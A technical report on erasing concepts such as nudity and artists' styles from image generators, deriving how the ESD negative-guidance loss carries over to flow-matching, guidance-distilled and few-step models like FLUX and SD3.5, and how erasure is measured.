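# Erasing concepts from guidance-distilled, few-step and flow-matching image generators

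## Background: how these image generators work and what erasure does to them

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Concept erasure means editing such a model after training so that it stops producing one chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a person, an object or nudity, but otherwise works as before. Erasure is in demand because developers train these models on billions of images from the web, from which the models learn to imitate living artists and produce pornography.

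Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort erasure methods into fine-tuning (further training of some of the weights), closed-form editing (computing new weights directly from an equation) and interventions at generation time. Interventions at generation time don't change the weights, so they offer little protection once a company publishes its model. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit images, which users could easily switch off. For version 2.0, the company retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and still found them in 417 from version 2.0.

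Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), briefly fine-tunes the model's weights using only the name of the concept and no images. Many later methods reuse its training objective. But that objective was designed for the image generators of 2022, and most of the features it relies on have since changed.

### Noise prediction

Stable Diffusion has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The third part is the network that generates the image, working entirely on latents. Most erasure methods edit this network.

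To train it, developers take the latent x of a real picture, mix in random Gaussian noise n, and feed the network the mixture z, the noise level σ (0 for a clean image, 1 for pure noise) and the picture's caption c. The network returns an estimate of the noise, written ε(z, c) for short although it depends on σ as well. Training reduces the squared error

‖n − ε(z, c)‖²

over many pictures and noise levels. Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts from pure noise, obtains the network's noise estimate for the user's prompt, removes part of that noise, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level, typically for 20 to 100 steps. Composition comes first and detail later. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model of 2023, needs about 30% of its steps to settle the structure of a picture.

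### Flow matching

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and the FLUX models of the company Black Forest Labs, use a simpler recipe called flow matching or rectified flow. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix picture and noise along a straight line:

z = (1 − σ)·x + σ·n

As σ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture travels from the clean latent to pure noise at a constant rate. That rate is the velocity:

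v = n − x

The network outputs an estimate of it, v(z, c), and training reduces the squared error between the estimate and n − x. Since the velocity points from image to noise, generation has to follow it backwards. The simplest sampler, Euler's method, goes from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ by

z′ = z − (σ − σ′)·v(z, c)

With four equal steps, the sampler would subtract a quarter of the current velocity each time.

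A velocity and a noise estimate hold the same information. Solving the two equations above gives n = z + (1 − σ)·v for the noise and x = z − σ·v for the picture, so both can be computed from the velocity, the latent and the noise level (at σ = 1 the noise is the latent itself). Esser and colleagues generalize this conversion and show that the flow-matching loss is a noise-prediction loss with a different weight on each noise level.

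The formula x = z − σ·v would give the finished picture in one step if the network could predict the exact velocity. But pure noise contains no clue about which picture belongs to it, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is the noise minus the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. A single full-length step therefore lands on that average, which is a blur. With smaller steps, the latent gradually takes on a particular picture and the estimates sharpen, but the path then bends. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* that the bending is worst at high noise levels. Because the path bends, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX dev, both flow-matching models, still run for 28 and 50 steps by default.

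The success of flow matching's straight path also depended on how often training used each noise level. Esser and colleagues trained 61 formulations on two datasets and ranked them by image quality under different sampler settings. Plain flow matching, which trains on all noise levels equally often, had an average rank of 5.67, behind classical noise prediction at 2.88. A version that trains more often on the middle noise levels reached 1.54, and its lead over noise prediction was widest at five sampling steps.

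This generation of models also uses a different architecture. Older Stable Diffusion models are U-Nets, convolutional networks that take in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers that join text and image tokens in one sequence and let them attend to each other. An erasure method that edits cross-attention layers therefore has to edit a different part of these models.

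### Classifier-free guidance

Samplers rarely use the prompted prediction as it comes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way of exaggerating the effect of the prompt. During training they replace the condition at random, in 10 or 20% of cases, with a null token, so that one network learns both prompted and unprompted prediction. For text models the null prompt ∅ can be an empty caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. At each sampling step the network then runs twice on the same latent, and the sampler combines the results:

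guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + ω·[ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the concept direction δ, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. The guidance scale ω sets how far to move in that direction. A value of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and anything above 1 goes past that prediction. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where ω = 1 + w, and both conventions are common. Guidance requires two passes through the network per step, or 56 for a 28-step image.

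Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. On small ImageNet pictures, raising the guidance weight w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can label with confidence, from 54 to 260. It also worsened the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 1.8 to 26.

For flow matching, the formula is the same, with velocities in place of noise predictions. Peng and Ma (2026) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* that, for an ideally trained model, δ is proportional to the gradient that points in the direction in which the latent most quickly becomes more likely to fit the prompt. (The sign depends on whether time runs towards the image or towards the noise.) They also show that strong guidance can overshoot the data. In a toy problem whose data clusters lie at distance 1 from the centre, guidance at scale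 3 steers samples towards a point at distance 3 at the start of sampling, where there are no data. Erasure uses the same δ but steers in the opposite direction.

### The ESD loss

Gandikota and colleagues begin with probabilities. They want a model whose chance of producing an image x equals the original model's chance divided by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. Images that clearly show the concept become rare, and the exponent η, the negative strength, says how rare. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a rule for noise predictions: for the concept prompt, the edited model should output the null-prompt prediction minus η times the concept direction. Written as a squared error, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the loss is

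‖ε′(z, c) − ( ε(z, ∅) − η·[ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)] )‖²

where ε′ is the model under edit and ε a frozen copy of the original. The part in round brackets is the negative-guidance target.

In each training step, the edited model starts from noise and partly denoises it under the concept prompt, such as "Van Gogh", to produce a latent z. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z twice, with the prompt and without it. The training program combines the two predictions into the target, then updates the edited model to move its own prediction for "Van Gogh" towards it. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 of these steps, with one latent per step. The method needs no training images because all the supervision comes from the frozen copy.

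The target has the form of classifier-free guidance with ω = −η. With η = 0, the edited model would treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. With η = 1, the usual value, its prediction is as far from the null-prompt prediction as the original model's was, but in the opposite direction. Ordinary guidance then enlarges the effect when someone uses the edited model. If the null-prompt prediction has not changed, the new concept direction is −η·δ, and a sampler with guidance scale 7 multiplies this by seven, moving further away from the concept. The loss therefore relies on a meaningful null-prompt prediction both in training and in use.

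ESD's training loss has no term for prompts unrelated to the erased concept. ESD protects the rest of the model only by keeping the training short and limiting which weights may change. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes the concept however the prompt is worded. That suits nudity, which prompts often produce without mentioning it, but it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. Many later methods add a separate loss to preserve the model's output for unrelated prompts.

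### LoRA

Updating every weight of a model with billions of them takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W the edited layer uses

W + B·A

where A has only r rows and B only r columns, with r much smaller than the dimensions of W. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries; with r = 16 the two factors together have 32,000. Training touches only A and B.

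A developer can save the product B·A separately from the model as a small file, add it to another model with layers of the same shape, or subtract it again. Erasure methods for large models often produce a LoRA, and so do some methods for making a model faster. A user who receives the erasure as a separate file can leave it out, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to merge it into the weights before release.

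### Guidance distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In image generators, the student normally has the teacher's size and architecture and starts from the teacher's weights. It saves computation by running the network fewer times, whereas students in language models are usually smaller than their teachers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a textbook by Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the goal as reproducing the teacher's sampling path or output distribution in far fewer steps. Guidance distillation has a narrower aim and does not change the number of steps.

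Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, devised guidance distillation to remove the second pass of classifier-free guidance. Their student model receives the guidance weight as an extra input. For each training latent, they draw a weight at random from a range, compute the teacher's guided prediction in two passes, and train the student to match it in one. For Stable Diffusion, this took 3,000 updates. The user can still adjust the guidance, but the network now combines the prompted and unprompted predictions internally.

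FLUX dev is the best-known model of this type. Black Forest Labs distilled it from FLUX pro, whose weights it has not published. FLUX dev takes the guidance scale as an input, makes one pass per step and runs 50 steps by default. Its prompted prediction already includes guidance, which is a problem for erasure methods.

### Few-step distillation

Meng and colleagues then reduced the number of steps in a second stage. They trained a student to cover in one step what its teacher covered in two, then made that student the next teacher and repeated the process, halving the number of steps each round. On small ImageNet images, students with 4 to 16 steps matched a teacher that took 1,024 steps of two passes each. Later work has mostly replaced these repeated rounds with a single round of training, in one of the following ways.

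Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) trains the student both to match the teacher and to produce images that a discriminator, a second network trained alongside it, can't tell from real ones. The discriminator's signal keeps one-step images from collapsing into a blurry average. Latent adversarial diffusion distillation (LADD) does the adversarial training in latent space. The teacher generates the training examples, and the discriminator works on the frozen teacher's internal features, so training never has to decode a full picture.

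A consistency model learns to jump from any point on the teacher's path straight to the end of the path. Training brings the model's outputs for neighbouring points on the same path closer together. Repeating this along the whole path teaches the model to map every point to the same final image. Latent consistency models (LCMs) do this in latent space and generate images in four to eight steps, jumping to a finished latent and then adding fresh noise before the next jump.

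**Shortcut.** Cai and colleagues designed ShortCutting Flow Matching (SCFM) for models that predict velocities. Take two consecutive Euler steps of lengths d₁ and d₂, starting from latents z₁ and z₂. The single velocity that would cover the same ground is their weighted average:

(d₁·v(z₁) + d₂·v(z₂)) / (d₁ + d₂)

The student trains to output this average at z₁, so that one long step reaches the same point as two short ones. The velocities in the formula come from the frozen teacher for part of each batch, and for the rest from a copy of the student whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's own. Using this copy lets the student learn longer and longer steps. The change fits in a LoRA. Cai and colleagues turned the 12-billion-weight FLUX dev into a three-step model in less than a day on one A100 GPU, and reported competitive quality even with ten training pictures.

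Few-step distillation usually builds guidance into the student. ADD and LADD students train against a guided teacher, then run in one pass per step with no guidance scale for the user to set. Ziv and Sharif (2026) call this "bake-in" in *Haste Makes Waste?*. Consistency students likewise retain the guidance scale used in distillation, so applying ordinary guidance on top of it guides the image twice. *Target-Driven Distillation* (2024) derives a correction for this case that mixes in some extra null-prompt prediction.

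### The models

The table lists the models that researchers have mostly used to test erasure. The settings for the FLUX and SD3.5 families are those Ziv and Sharif use, and the step ranges for SDXL Turbo and SDXL-LCM are those Gandikota and Bau report. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same architecture as version 1.4, the model used in the original ESD experiments.

| Model | Predicts | Default steps | How guidance enters | Known teacher |
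|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | noise | about 50 | second pass with null prompt | none |
| SD-Turbo | noise | 1–4 | trained in, no setting | SD 2.1 (ADD) |
| SDXL Turbo | noise | 1–4 | trained in, no setting | SDXL (ADD) |
| LCM variants | noise, converted to a clean latent | 4–8 | trained in at the distillation scale | the model each starts from, e.g. SDXL |
| SD3.5 Large | velocity | 28 | second pass with null prompt, scale 3.5 | none |
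| SD3.5 Turbo | velocity | 4 | trained in, no setting | SD3.5 Large (ADD) |
| FLUX dev | velocity | 50 | scale as an input, 3.5 | FLUX pro (guidance distillation only) |
| FLUX schnell | velocity | 4 | trained in, no setting | undisclosed (LADD) |
| FLUX SCFM | velocity | 4 | scale as an input, 5 | FLUX dev (SCFM) |

Black Forest Labs has said that it distilled FLUX schnell with LADD but has not named the teacher model, so differences between FLUX dev and FLUX schnell may not come from the distillation. Ziv and Sharif therefore applied the recipe of Cai and colleagues to FLUX dev, making FLUX SCFM, a student with a known teacher. This distillation is light, however, so results on FLUX SCFM may not hold for students trained with ADD or LADD.

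### How researchers measure erasure

An erasure has to remove the concept and leave everything else unchanged, and researchers use different metrics for each requirement. For nudity, the concept researchers test most, the usual measure of removal is the unsafe rate, which is the share of generated images that an automatic detector flags.

NudeNet is a convolutional network that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds at least one of five kinds of exposed body part with a confidence above 0.2. SD-Checker is the filter from the early Stable Diffusion releases. It converts the image into a vector with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, and flags the image if the vector is too close to any of a fixed set of unsafe concepts.

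The two detectors tend to rank models similarly but flag very different shares of images. On the unedited FLUX dev, NudeNet flags 26% of the images and SD-Checker 61%. An unsafe rate therefore means little unless the detector is named. The prompts matter just as much. Gandikota and colleagues had tested ESD on I2P, an existing benchmark of 4,703 prompts. Ziv and Sharif found I2P not explicit enough, so they took 1,000 prompts from a more explicit collection and called the set NSFW-1k.

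Because a user can try again, they also report each rate "at 5 seeds" (NudeNet@5, SD-Checker@5). The model draws five images for each prompt from different starting noise, and the prompt counts as unsafe if the detector flags any of them. For the unedited SD3.5 Large, the NudeNet rate rises from 24% with one image to 52% with five. If every prompt carried the same risk and the draws were independent, the rate with five images would be about 75%, so the flagged images must cluster on certain prompts.

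For the other half, Ziv and Sharif rely mainly on HPSv2, a model trained on large numbers of human choices between images. It predicts how much people would like a picture for a given prompt. Its scores fall in a narrow range. SD3.5 Turbo scores 0.287 with its normal four steps and 0.255 with one, so a loss of 0.03 is about the same as the loss from cutting four steps to one, and a loss of 0.003 is slight.

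The CLIP score is the similarity between the CLIP vectors of an image and a text, which many papers multiply by 100. After a good erasure, the score stays high between unrelated prompts and their images, but falls between the erased concept's name and images generated from that concept's prompt. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using the internal features of an image-recognition network, with 0 for identical pictures. Researchers use it to compare images generated from the same prompt and starting noise before and after the edit. The distance should be large for the erased concept and small for anything else. A large distance doesn't show by itself that the concept is gone, since a ruined picture is also far from the original.

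All of these are automatic. Ziv and Sharif call human judgement the gold standard but did not use it, because annotators would have had to view large amounts of explicit material.

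## Rewriting the negative-guidance objective for velocities

Gandikota and colleagues wrote the ESD loss for a network that predicts noise, whereas FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict velocities. The negative-guidance target converts exactly from noise to velocity, but the conversion changes how heavily the loss counts errors at each noise level. This affects which features of a picture the erasure alters.

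### Converting the target

Solving the earlier relation n = z + (1 − σ)·v for the velocity gives

v = (n − z) / (1 − σ)

The same formula turns a noise estimate ε(z, c) into a velocity estimate v(z, c) at any noise level below 1. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) tabulates the conversions between image, noise and velocity.

Multiplied out, the negative-guidance target for noise is (1 + η)·ε(z, ∅) − η·ε(z, c). The coefficients 1 + η and −η sum to one. To convert the target, subtract z and divide by 1 − σ. Since z equals (1 + η)·z − η·z, each prediction can take its own share of the subtraction:

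[(1 + η)·ε(z, ∅) − η·ε(z, c) − z] / (1 − σ) = (1 + η)·v(z, ∅) − η·v(z, c)

The right-hand side is the null-prompt velocity minus η times the concept direction, which is the ESD rule applied to velocities. The equality follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for every η and even for badly trained networks, as long as both predictions use the same latent and noise level, as they do in ESD.

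In a one-dimensional example, the latent is z = 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and η = 1. The frozen model predicts noise of 0.2 for the null prompt and 0.6 for the concept.

| | Noise | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Null prompt | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Concept prompt | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Concept direction δ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Negative-guidance target | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The noise target is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which converts to a velocity of (−0.2 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.4. Applying the rule directly to the velocities gives the same result, −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. The concept direction is a difference of two predictions, so z cancels and only the division by 0.5 remains.

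A rule whose coefficients did not sum to one would fail this test. If a developer trained the model towards the concept prediction with its sign flipped, the noise target of −0.6 would convert to a velocity of −2.2, but flipping the sign of the velocity directly gives −0.2. Negative prompting, which steers a sampler away from an unwanted prompt without training, passes the test. In the form given by *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), it subtracts λ times the unwanted concept's direction from the prediction for the user's prompt, so the coefficients are 1, −λ and λ, which sum to one.

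Ziv and Sharif state the ESD loss directly in velocities, and EraseAnything, an erasure method for FLUX, trains with that version, according to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026).

### Errors at high noise count for more

The edited model's prediction converts by the same formula as the target, so the gap between them also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − σ). Squaring gives

velocity loss = noise loss / (1 − σ)²

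The factor is about 1.2 at σ = 0.1, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 0.9. In the example, the edited model starts as a copy of the original, and its error is 0.8 on the noise target and 1.6 on the velocity target. The squared errors are 0.64 and 2.56, so the velocity error is four times as large once squared.

At σ = 1, where sampling begins, the latent is pure noise z, so the correct noise prediction is z for every prompt. The noise form of the concept direction is therefore zero, and training on it teaches the model nothing about the first step. But the velocity form still depends on the prompt. For an ideal model, the velocity at pure noise is z minus the average image for the prompt, so the concept direction is the average of all images minus the average image of the concept.

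Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, express the noise, velocity and image losses as weights on the same squared velocity error. In this report's notation the weights are (1 − σ)², 1 and σ²:

| Loss measured on | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The velocity loss therefore lies between the other two. It gives high noise levels more weight only relative to the noise loss, which gives them almost none, even though a small error in predicted noise matters a great deal there. At σ = 0.9, a noise error of 0.1 shifts the implied image by 0.9, while at σ = 0.1 it shifts it by about 0.01. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) averages this effect over a typical distribution of training noise levels and finds that equal squared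 errors in noise and in velocity produce image errors that differ by a factor of about 50.

These ratios compare two losses on one network. They do not imply that a noise-predicting network is equivalent to a separately trained velocity-predicting one, as Ma and colleagues point out. Pretraining has already fixed what the network predicts, but an erasure developer can still choose the loss.

The choice of weighting affects the result because real networks cannot fit the target exactly. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Flow Matching* that all such weightings have the same ideal solution, and an edited model that met the erasure target on every latent would have zero loss under any of them. Erasure falls further short of that solution than most training does, because it runs briefly and changes only some of the weights, so the weighting determines at which noise levels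 the edited model comes closest to the target.

### Undoing the weighting

The direct fix is to multiply the velocity loss by (1 − σ)², which restores the noise loss exactly. Ma and colleagues show that one can instead change how often each noise level is sampled, which on average has the same effect as weighting its loss, apart from a constant factor.

The noise loss requires σ to have density 3·(1 − σ)². One draw in eight falls above σ = 0.5, and one in a thousand above σ = 0.9. An ESD run of 1,000 steps with one latent each would draw, on average, one latent from the top tenth of the noise range. With even sampling and an explicit weight, the run would draw about a hundred, but multiply the loss on each by 0.01 or less. The two schemes agree in expectation, but a short run can differ noticeably from it.

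Developers of flow-matching models rarely sample σ evenly during pretraining. The best version in the comparison by Esser and colleagues uses a logit-normal distribution, which draws a number from a bell curve and maps it to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. The density is highest at σ = 0.5 and vanishes at both ends. With even sampling, the velocity loss counts a given noise error 25 times as much at σ = 0.9 as at σ = 0.5. An erasure run that used logit-normal sampling would partly undo this extra weight on high noise, because it would draw σ = 0.9 about a quarter as often as σ = 0.5, reducing the ratio to about 6.

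Large pictures need more noise to hide their content, so developers of high-resolution models shift the noise levels upwards. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the paper on an image-editing model in the FLUX family, shows that the shift Esser and colleagues found best at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels moves the centre of the logit-normal distribution from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.75. By that distribution's formula, the share of draws above σ = 0.9 rises from about 1 in 70 to about 1 in 7. The ratio of 6 becomes roughly 70, so copying this shift would strengthen the emphasis on high noise instead of removing it.

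ESD takes its latents from a sampling run, so the sampler's steps determine the mix of noise levels. Applying the same shift to an evenly spaced sampler puts a quarter of the steps above σ = 0.9 instead of a tenth. A developer who ports ESD to a new model by replacing noise with velocity in the code may therefore unintentionally change how much each noise level counts in training, through both the loss and the sampler.

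### What the high-noise steps decide

*Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (Cai, Su and Wang, 2026) proves a version of the rule that layout comes before detail, for an ideal model. An unguided path heads first towards the average of all the data, then into the region the data spans, and finally towards one local cluster. A guided path heads first towards an average shifted further in the direction of the prompt. Near a cluster that fits the prompt, the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions shrinks extremely fast, and guidance stops having an effect.

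*Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) also finds, for two classes of high-dimensional data, that guidance acts only until the path has settled on the class in the prompt. Erasure uses the same gap, δ, which is close to zero once a path has settled on the erased concept. The negative-guidance target is then almost the same as the null-prompt prediction, so the remaining steps complete the image with the concept still in it. Removing an object therefore requires changing the prediction at fairly high noise.

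However, the change can go too far. In Peng and Ma's toy problem, where the clusters lie on a circle of radius 1, the unprompted prediction at first points to the centre. Substituting a guidance scale of −η into their formula gives the ESD target, which for η = 1 points to the spot opposite the concept's cluster, still at distance 1. If a user then runs the edited model with ordinary guidance at scale 3, that point moves out to distance 3, where there are no data. A loss that weights high noise heavily trains the model to match this part of the target most closely. Few-step students are a difficult case because small changes to their latents or weights disturb them more than similar changes disturb their teachers.

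The best weighting for erasure has to be found by experiment, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. Gagneux and colleagues trained velocity-predicting networks from scratch on small images and varied only the loss weighting. The noise-loss weighting gave the best image quality, with the velocity weighting close behind. This suggests that a noise-weighted loss doesn't harm a velocity model, at least when training has to cover the whole range of images.

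Fine-tuning seems to work better with the opposite emphasis. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model with rewards. This is closer to erasure because it changes a finished model's behaviour. Rewards for showing a car worked best with the strongest emphasis on high noise. A reward for matching the edges of reference pictures worked best near the image-loss weighting, which still emphasises high noise more than the velocity loss does. For three rewards, shifting the emphasis from high to lower noise during training beat every fixed weighting they tried. By analogy, the velocity loss should help to remove objects or nudity, while removing a painter's brushwork may need more training at low noise. The analogy is loose, because the model produced pictures of 32 by 32 pixels without text prompts.

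### The target as a tilted distribution

The ESD rule began as a statement about probabilities, and this reading also carries over to velocities. It relies on the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy latents, which points in the direction in which a latent becomes more probable fastest. For an ideal model, the score is s(z, c) = −ε(z, c)/σ. Substituting this into the conversion formula gives the score-velocity identity:

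v(z, c) = −[z + σ·s(z, c)] / (1 − σ)

Peng and Ma give the same identity with time running from noise to image, so their velocity has the opposite sign. Taking the difference between the prompted and unprompted versions, and applying Bayes' rule, leaves

δ = −σ/(1 − σ) · ∇log P(c | z)

where P(c | z) is the probability that the noisy latent z comes from a picture showing the concept. The minus sign is there because the velocity points towards noise.

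In terms of scores, the target is ∇log p(z) − η·∇log P(c | z). This is the score of the distribution that Gandikota and colleagues started from, written for noisy latents, with a density proportional to

p(z) / P(c | z)^η

or equivalently p(z)^(1+η) · p(z | c)^(−η), whose exponents again sum to one. It is the original model's unprompted distribution tilted away from the concept.

The tilt favors pictures that are unlike the concept, which goes further than removing pictures that show it. With η = 1, a picture with a 90% probability of showing the concept keeps almost its original weight, while one with a probability of 1% gains a factor of 100 and one with a probability of 0.01% gains a factor of 10,000. A viewer would say that neither of the last two shows the concept, yet the tilt raises the weight of the second a hundred times more than that of the first.

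### Why the sampler draws from a different distribution

An edited model that met its target exactly would still not produce images from the tilted distribution, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) explain in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. A sampler draws correctly from a distribution if, at each noise level, it uses the score of that distribution with that much noise added. For the tilted distribution, this means tilting first and then adding noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the prompted and unprompted distributions and then tilts the results. This gives different densities, which generally aren't noised versions of any single distribution of clean images.

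Bradley and Nakkiran solve a case in one dimension. The unprompted data form a bell curve with variance 2, and the data for the prompt a narrower one with variance 1 and the same centre. For guidance scale ω, the tilted distribution has variance 2/(ω + 1), but a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, produces variance 2^(1−ω). They use positive scales. The sampler's equations have the same solution for negative ones, so setting ω = −η gives the case for erasure:

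| η | Variance of the tilted distribution | Variance the sampler produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 1 | none exists | 4 |

With η = 1, the usual setting, the tilted density in this example is constant along the whole line, so its integral is infinite. The formula behind ESD therefore need not describe a probability distribution. The sampler still produces a Gaussian, with twice the variance of the unprompted data. Bradley and Nakkiran worked with classical diffusion, but deterministic flow-matching sampling gives the same result because latents on the two paths differ only by a rescaling.

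Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive what a deterministic guided sampler draws from in general. Their theorem allows any real guidance scale, so it covers erasure wherever the tilted density has a finite total. With ω = −η, the result is the tilted density multiplied by

exp( −½·η·(1 + η) · ∫ g² · ‖∇log P(c | z)‖² )

The integral runs along the path that leads to the image, and g is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The correction makes an image rarer if its path passes through regions where the prompted and unprompted predictions strongly disagree. In the one-dimensional example these are the paths to the tails, which is why the sampler's variance is 2.83 instead of 4. At the usual strength, η = 1, the coefficient η·(1 + η) equals 2, the same as for ordinary guidance at scale 2, so the correction isn't negligible.

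For flow matching, Peng and Ma call the tilted density "only an instantaneous score interpretation". It correctly describes the direction at one latent and one noise level, but the final image depends on all the steps. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026) also introduces guidance through tilted distributions, then warns that the real dynamics of guidance are subtler. The tilt explains why the ESD target leads away from the concept, but we have to generate images to find out how often the edited model still shows the concept, because the tilt can't predict that.

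### A fixed strength for every latent

Another mismatch comes from keeping η constant. Suppose the aim were simply the original distribution without the pictures that show the concept. At each noise level, the density of that distribution is proportional to p(z)·(1 − P(c | z)). Here the order of operations causes no trouble, because "does not show the concept" is an ordinary condition on clean pictures, and its score is

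∇log p(z) − P(c | z)/(1 − P(c | z)) · ∇log P(c | z)

Comparing this with the ESD target shows that the correct η would be the odds that the latent leads to the concept, which are 0.11 when the probability is 10%, 1 when it is 50% and 99 when it is 99%. The constant η = 1 is therefore too weak for latents that almost certainly lead to the concept and too strong for those already unlikely to lead to it.

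In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about negative prompting: a constant scale can be far from optimal or fail completely. Their method estimates the probability during sampling and adjusts the guidance strength to match. When they removed single classes from models of handwritten digits and small photographs, the method suppressed the unwanted class better than the baselines and kept the remaining classes better balanced.

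The odds are hard to use with free-text prompts, though. *Concept Removal Guidance* points out that when the probability is close to 1, a small error in estimating it changes the guidance strength enormously. "Everything except nudity" is also not one coherent class of pictures a model could learn to recognise. A constant η avoids estimating the probability, but the guidance keeps pushing away from the concept after it has gone.

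## When guidance is trained into the weights: FLUX dev

In an ordinary model, the ESD target compares two raw predictions, and guidance is applied only during image generation. FLUX dev's prompted prediction already contains guidance. The model's page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, lists guidance distillation as the training method but gives no details, so the best guide to how such a model works is the original method by Meng and colleagues. They convert the guidance scale into a vector of sines and cosines and feed it to the network the same way as the noise level. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the newer FLUX.2 also takes a guidance scale.

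A developer can still run the ESD loss on a guidance-distilled model, giving the frozen copy the same guidance scale in both passes. But the difference between the copy's two predictions now depends on that scale.

### The ideal case

Suppose the distillation was exact. Write v for the teacher's velocity, δ for the teacher's concept direction v(z, c) − v(z, ∅), and u for the velocity the student returns. Then

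u(z, c, ω) = v(z, ∅) + ω·δ

With an empty prompt, δ is zero, so u(z, ∅, ω) = v(z, ∅) at every scale. The student's own concept direction is therefore

u(z, c, ω) − u(z, ∅, ω) = ω·δ

and the negative-guidance target becomes

v(z, ∅) − η·ω·δ

An ordinary model's target is v(z, ∅) − η·δ, which a sampler with guidance scale ω turns into

v(z, ∅) + ω·[(v(z, ∅) − η·δ) − v(z, ∅)] = v(z, ∅) − η·ω·δ

The two velocities are the same. In the ordinary model the sampler multiplies the edit by ω during generation, and in the distilled model the training target already includes that factor. The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with η = 1 and a guidance scale of 3.5, gives:

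| | Ordinary model | Guidance-distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Null-prompt output | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Concept output before erasure | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Concept direction | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Erasure target | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Velocity the sampler uses after erasure | −3.4 | −3.4 |

ESD should therefore work on FLUX dev without any change to its formula, as long as the null-prompt output is faithful to the teacher's.

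During training, the distilled model's output has to move ω times as far as an undistilled model's, from v(z, ∅) + ω·δ to v(z, ∅) − η·ω·δ, so at scale 3.5 the squared loss starts about 12 times as high. A developer who adds a second loss to protect unrelated prompts may have to rebalance the two losses.

An ordinary sampler computes the null-prompt output at every step, so if the edit accidentally shifts that output by e, the guided velocity shifts by (1 − ω)·e, which is −2.5·e at ω = 3.5. FLUX dev's sampler never computes the null-prompt output for a prompted image. A good null-prompt prediction is needed only during erasure, when it comes from the frozen copy.

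### The guidance sweep

Without FLUX pro's weights, nobody outside Black Forest Labs can compare FLUX dev with its teacher directly. But the derivation also predicts that FLUX dev's own concept direction should grow in proportion to the guidance scale. To measure this, Ziv and Sharif mixed real photographs with noise at random levels. For 1,000 such latents, they computed the difference between the model's velocities for "nudity" and for the empty prompt, and averaged its length.

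| Model | Change of scale | Average length of concept direction | Growth in scale | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX dev | 1 to 3.5 | 17.8 to 64.1 | 3.5 times | 3.6 times |
| FLUX SCFM | 1 to 5 | 18.6 to 90.2 | 5 times | 4.85 times |

At equal scales, the concept directions of FLUX dev and its student FLUX SCFM have nearly the same length. Both models come within about 3% of the prediction.

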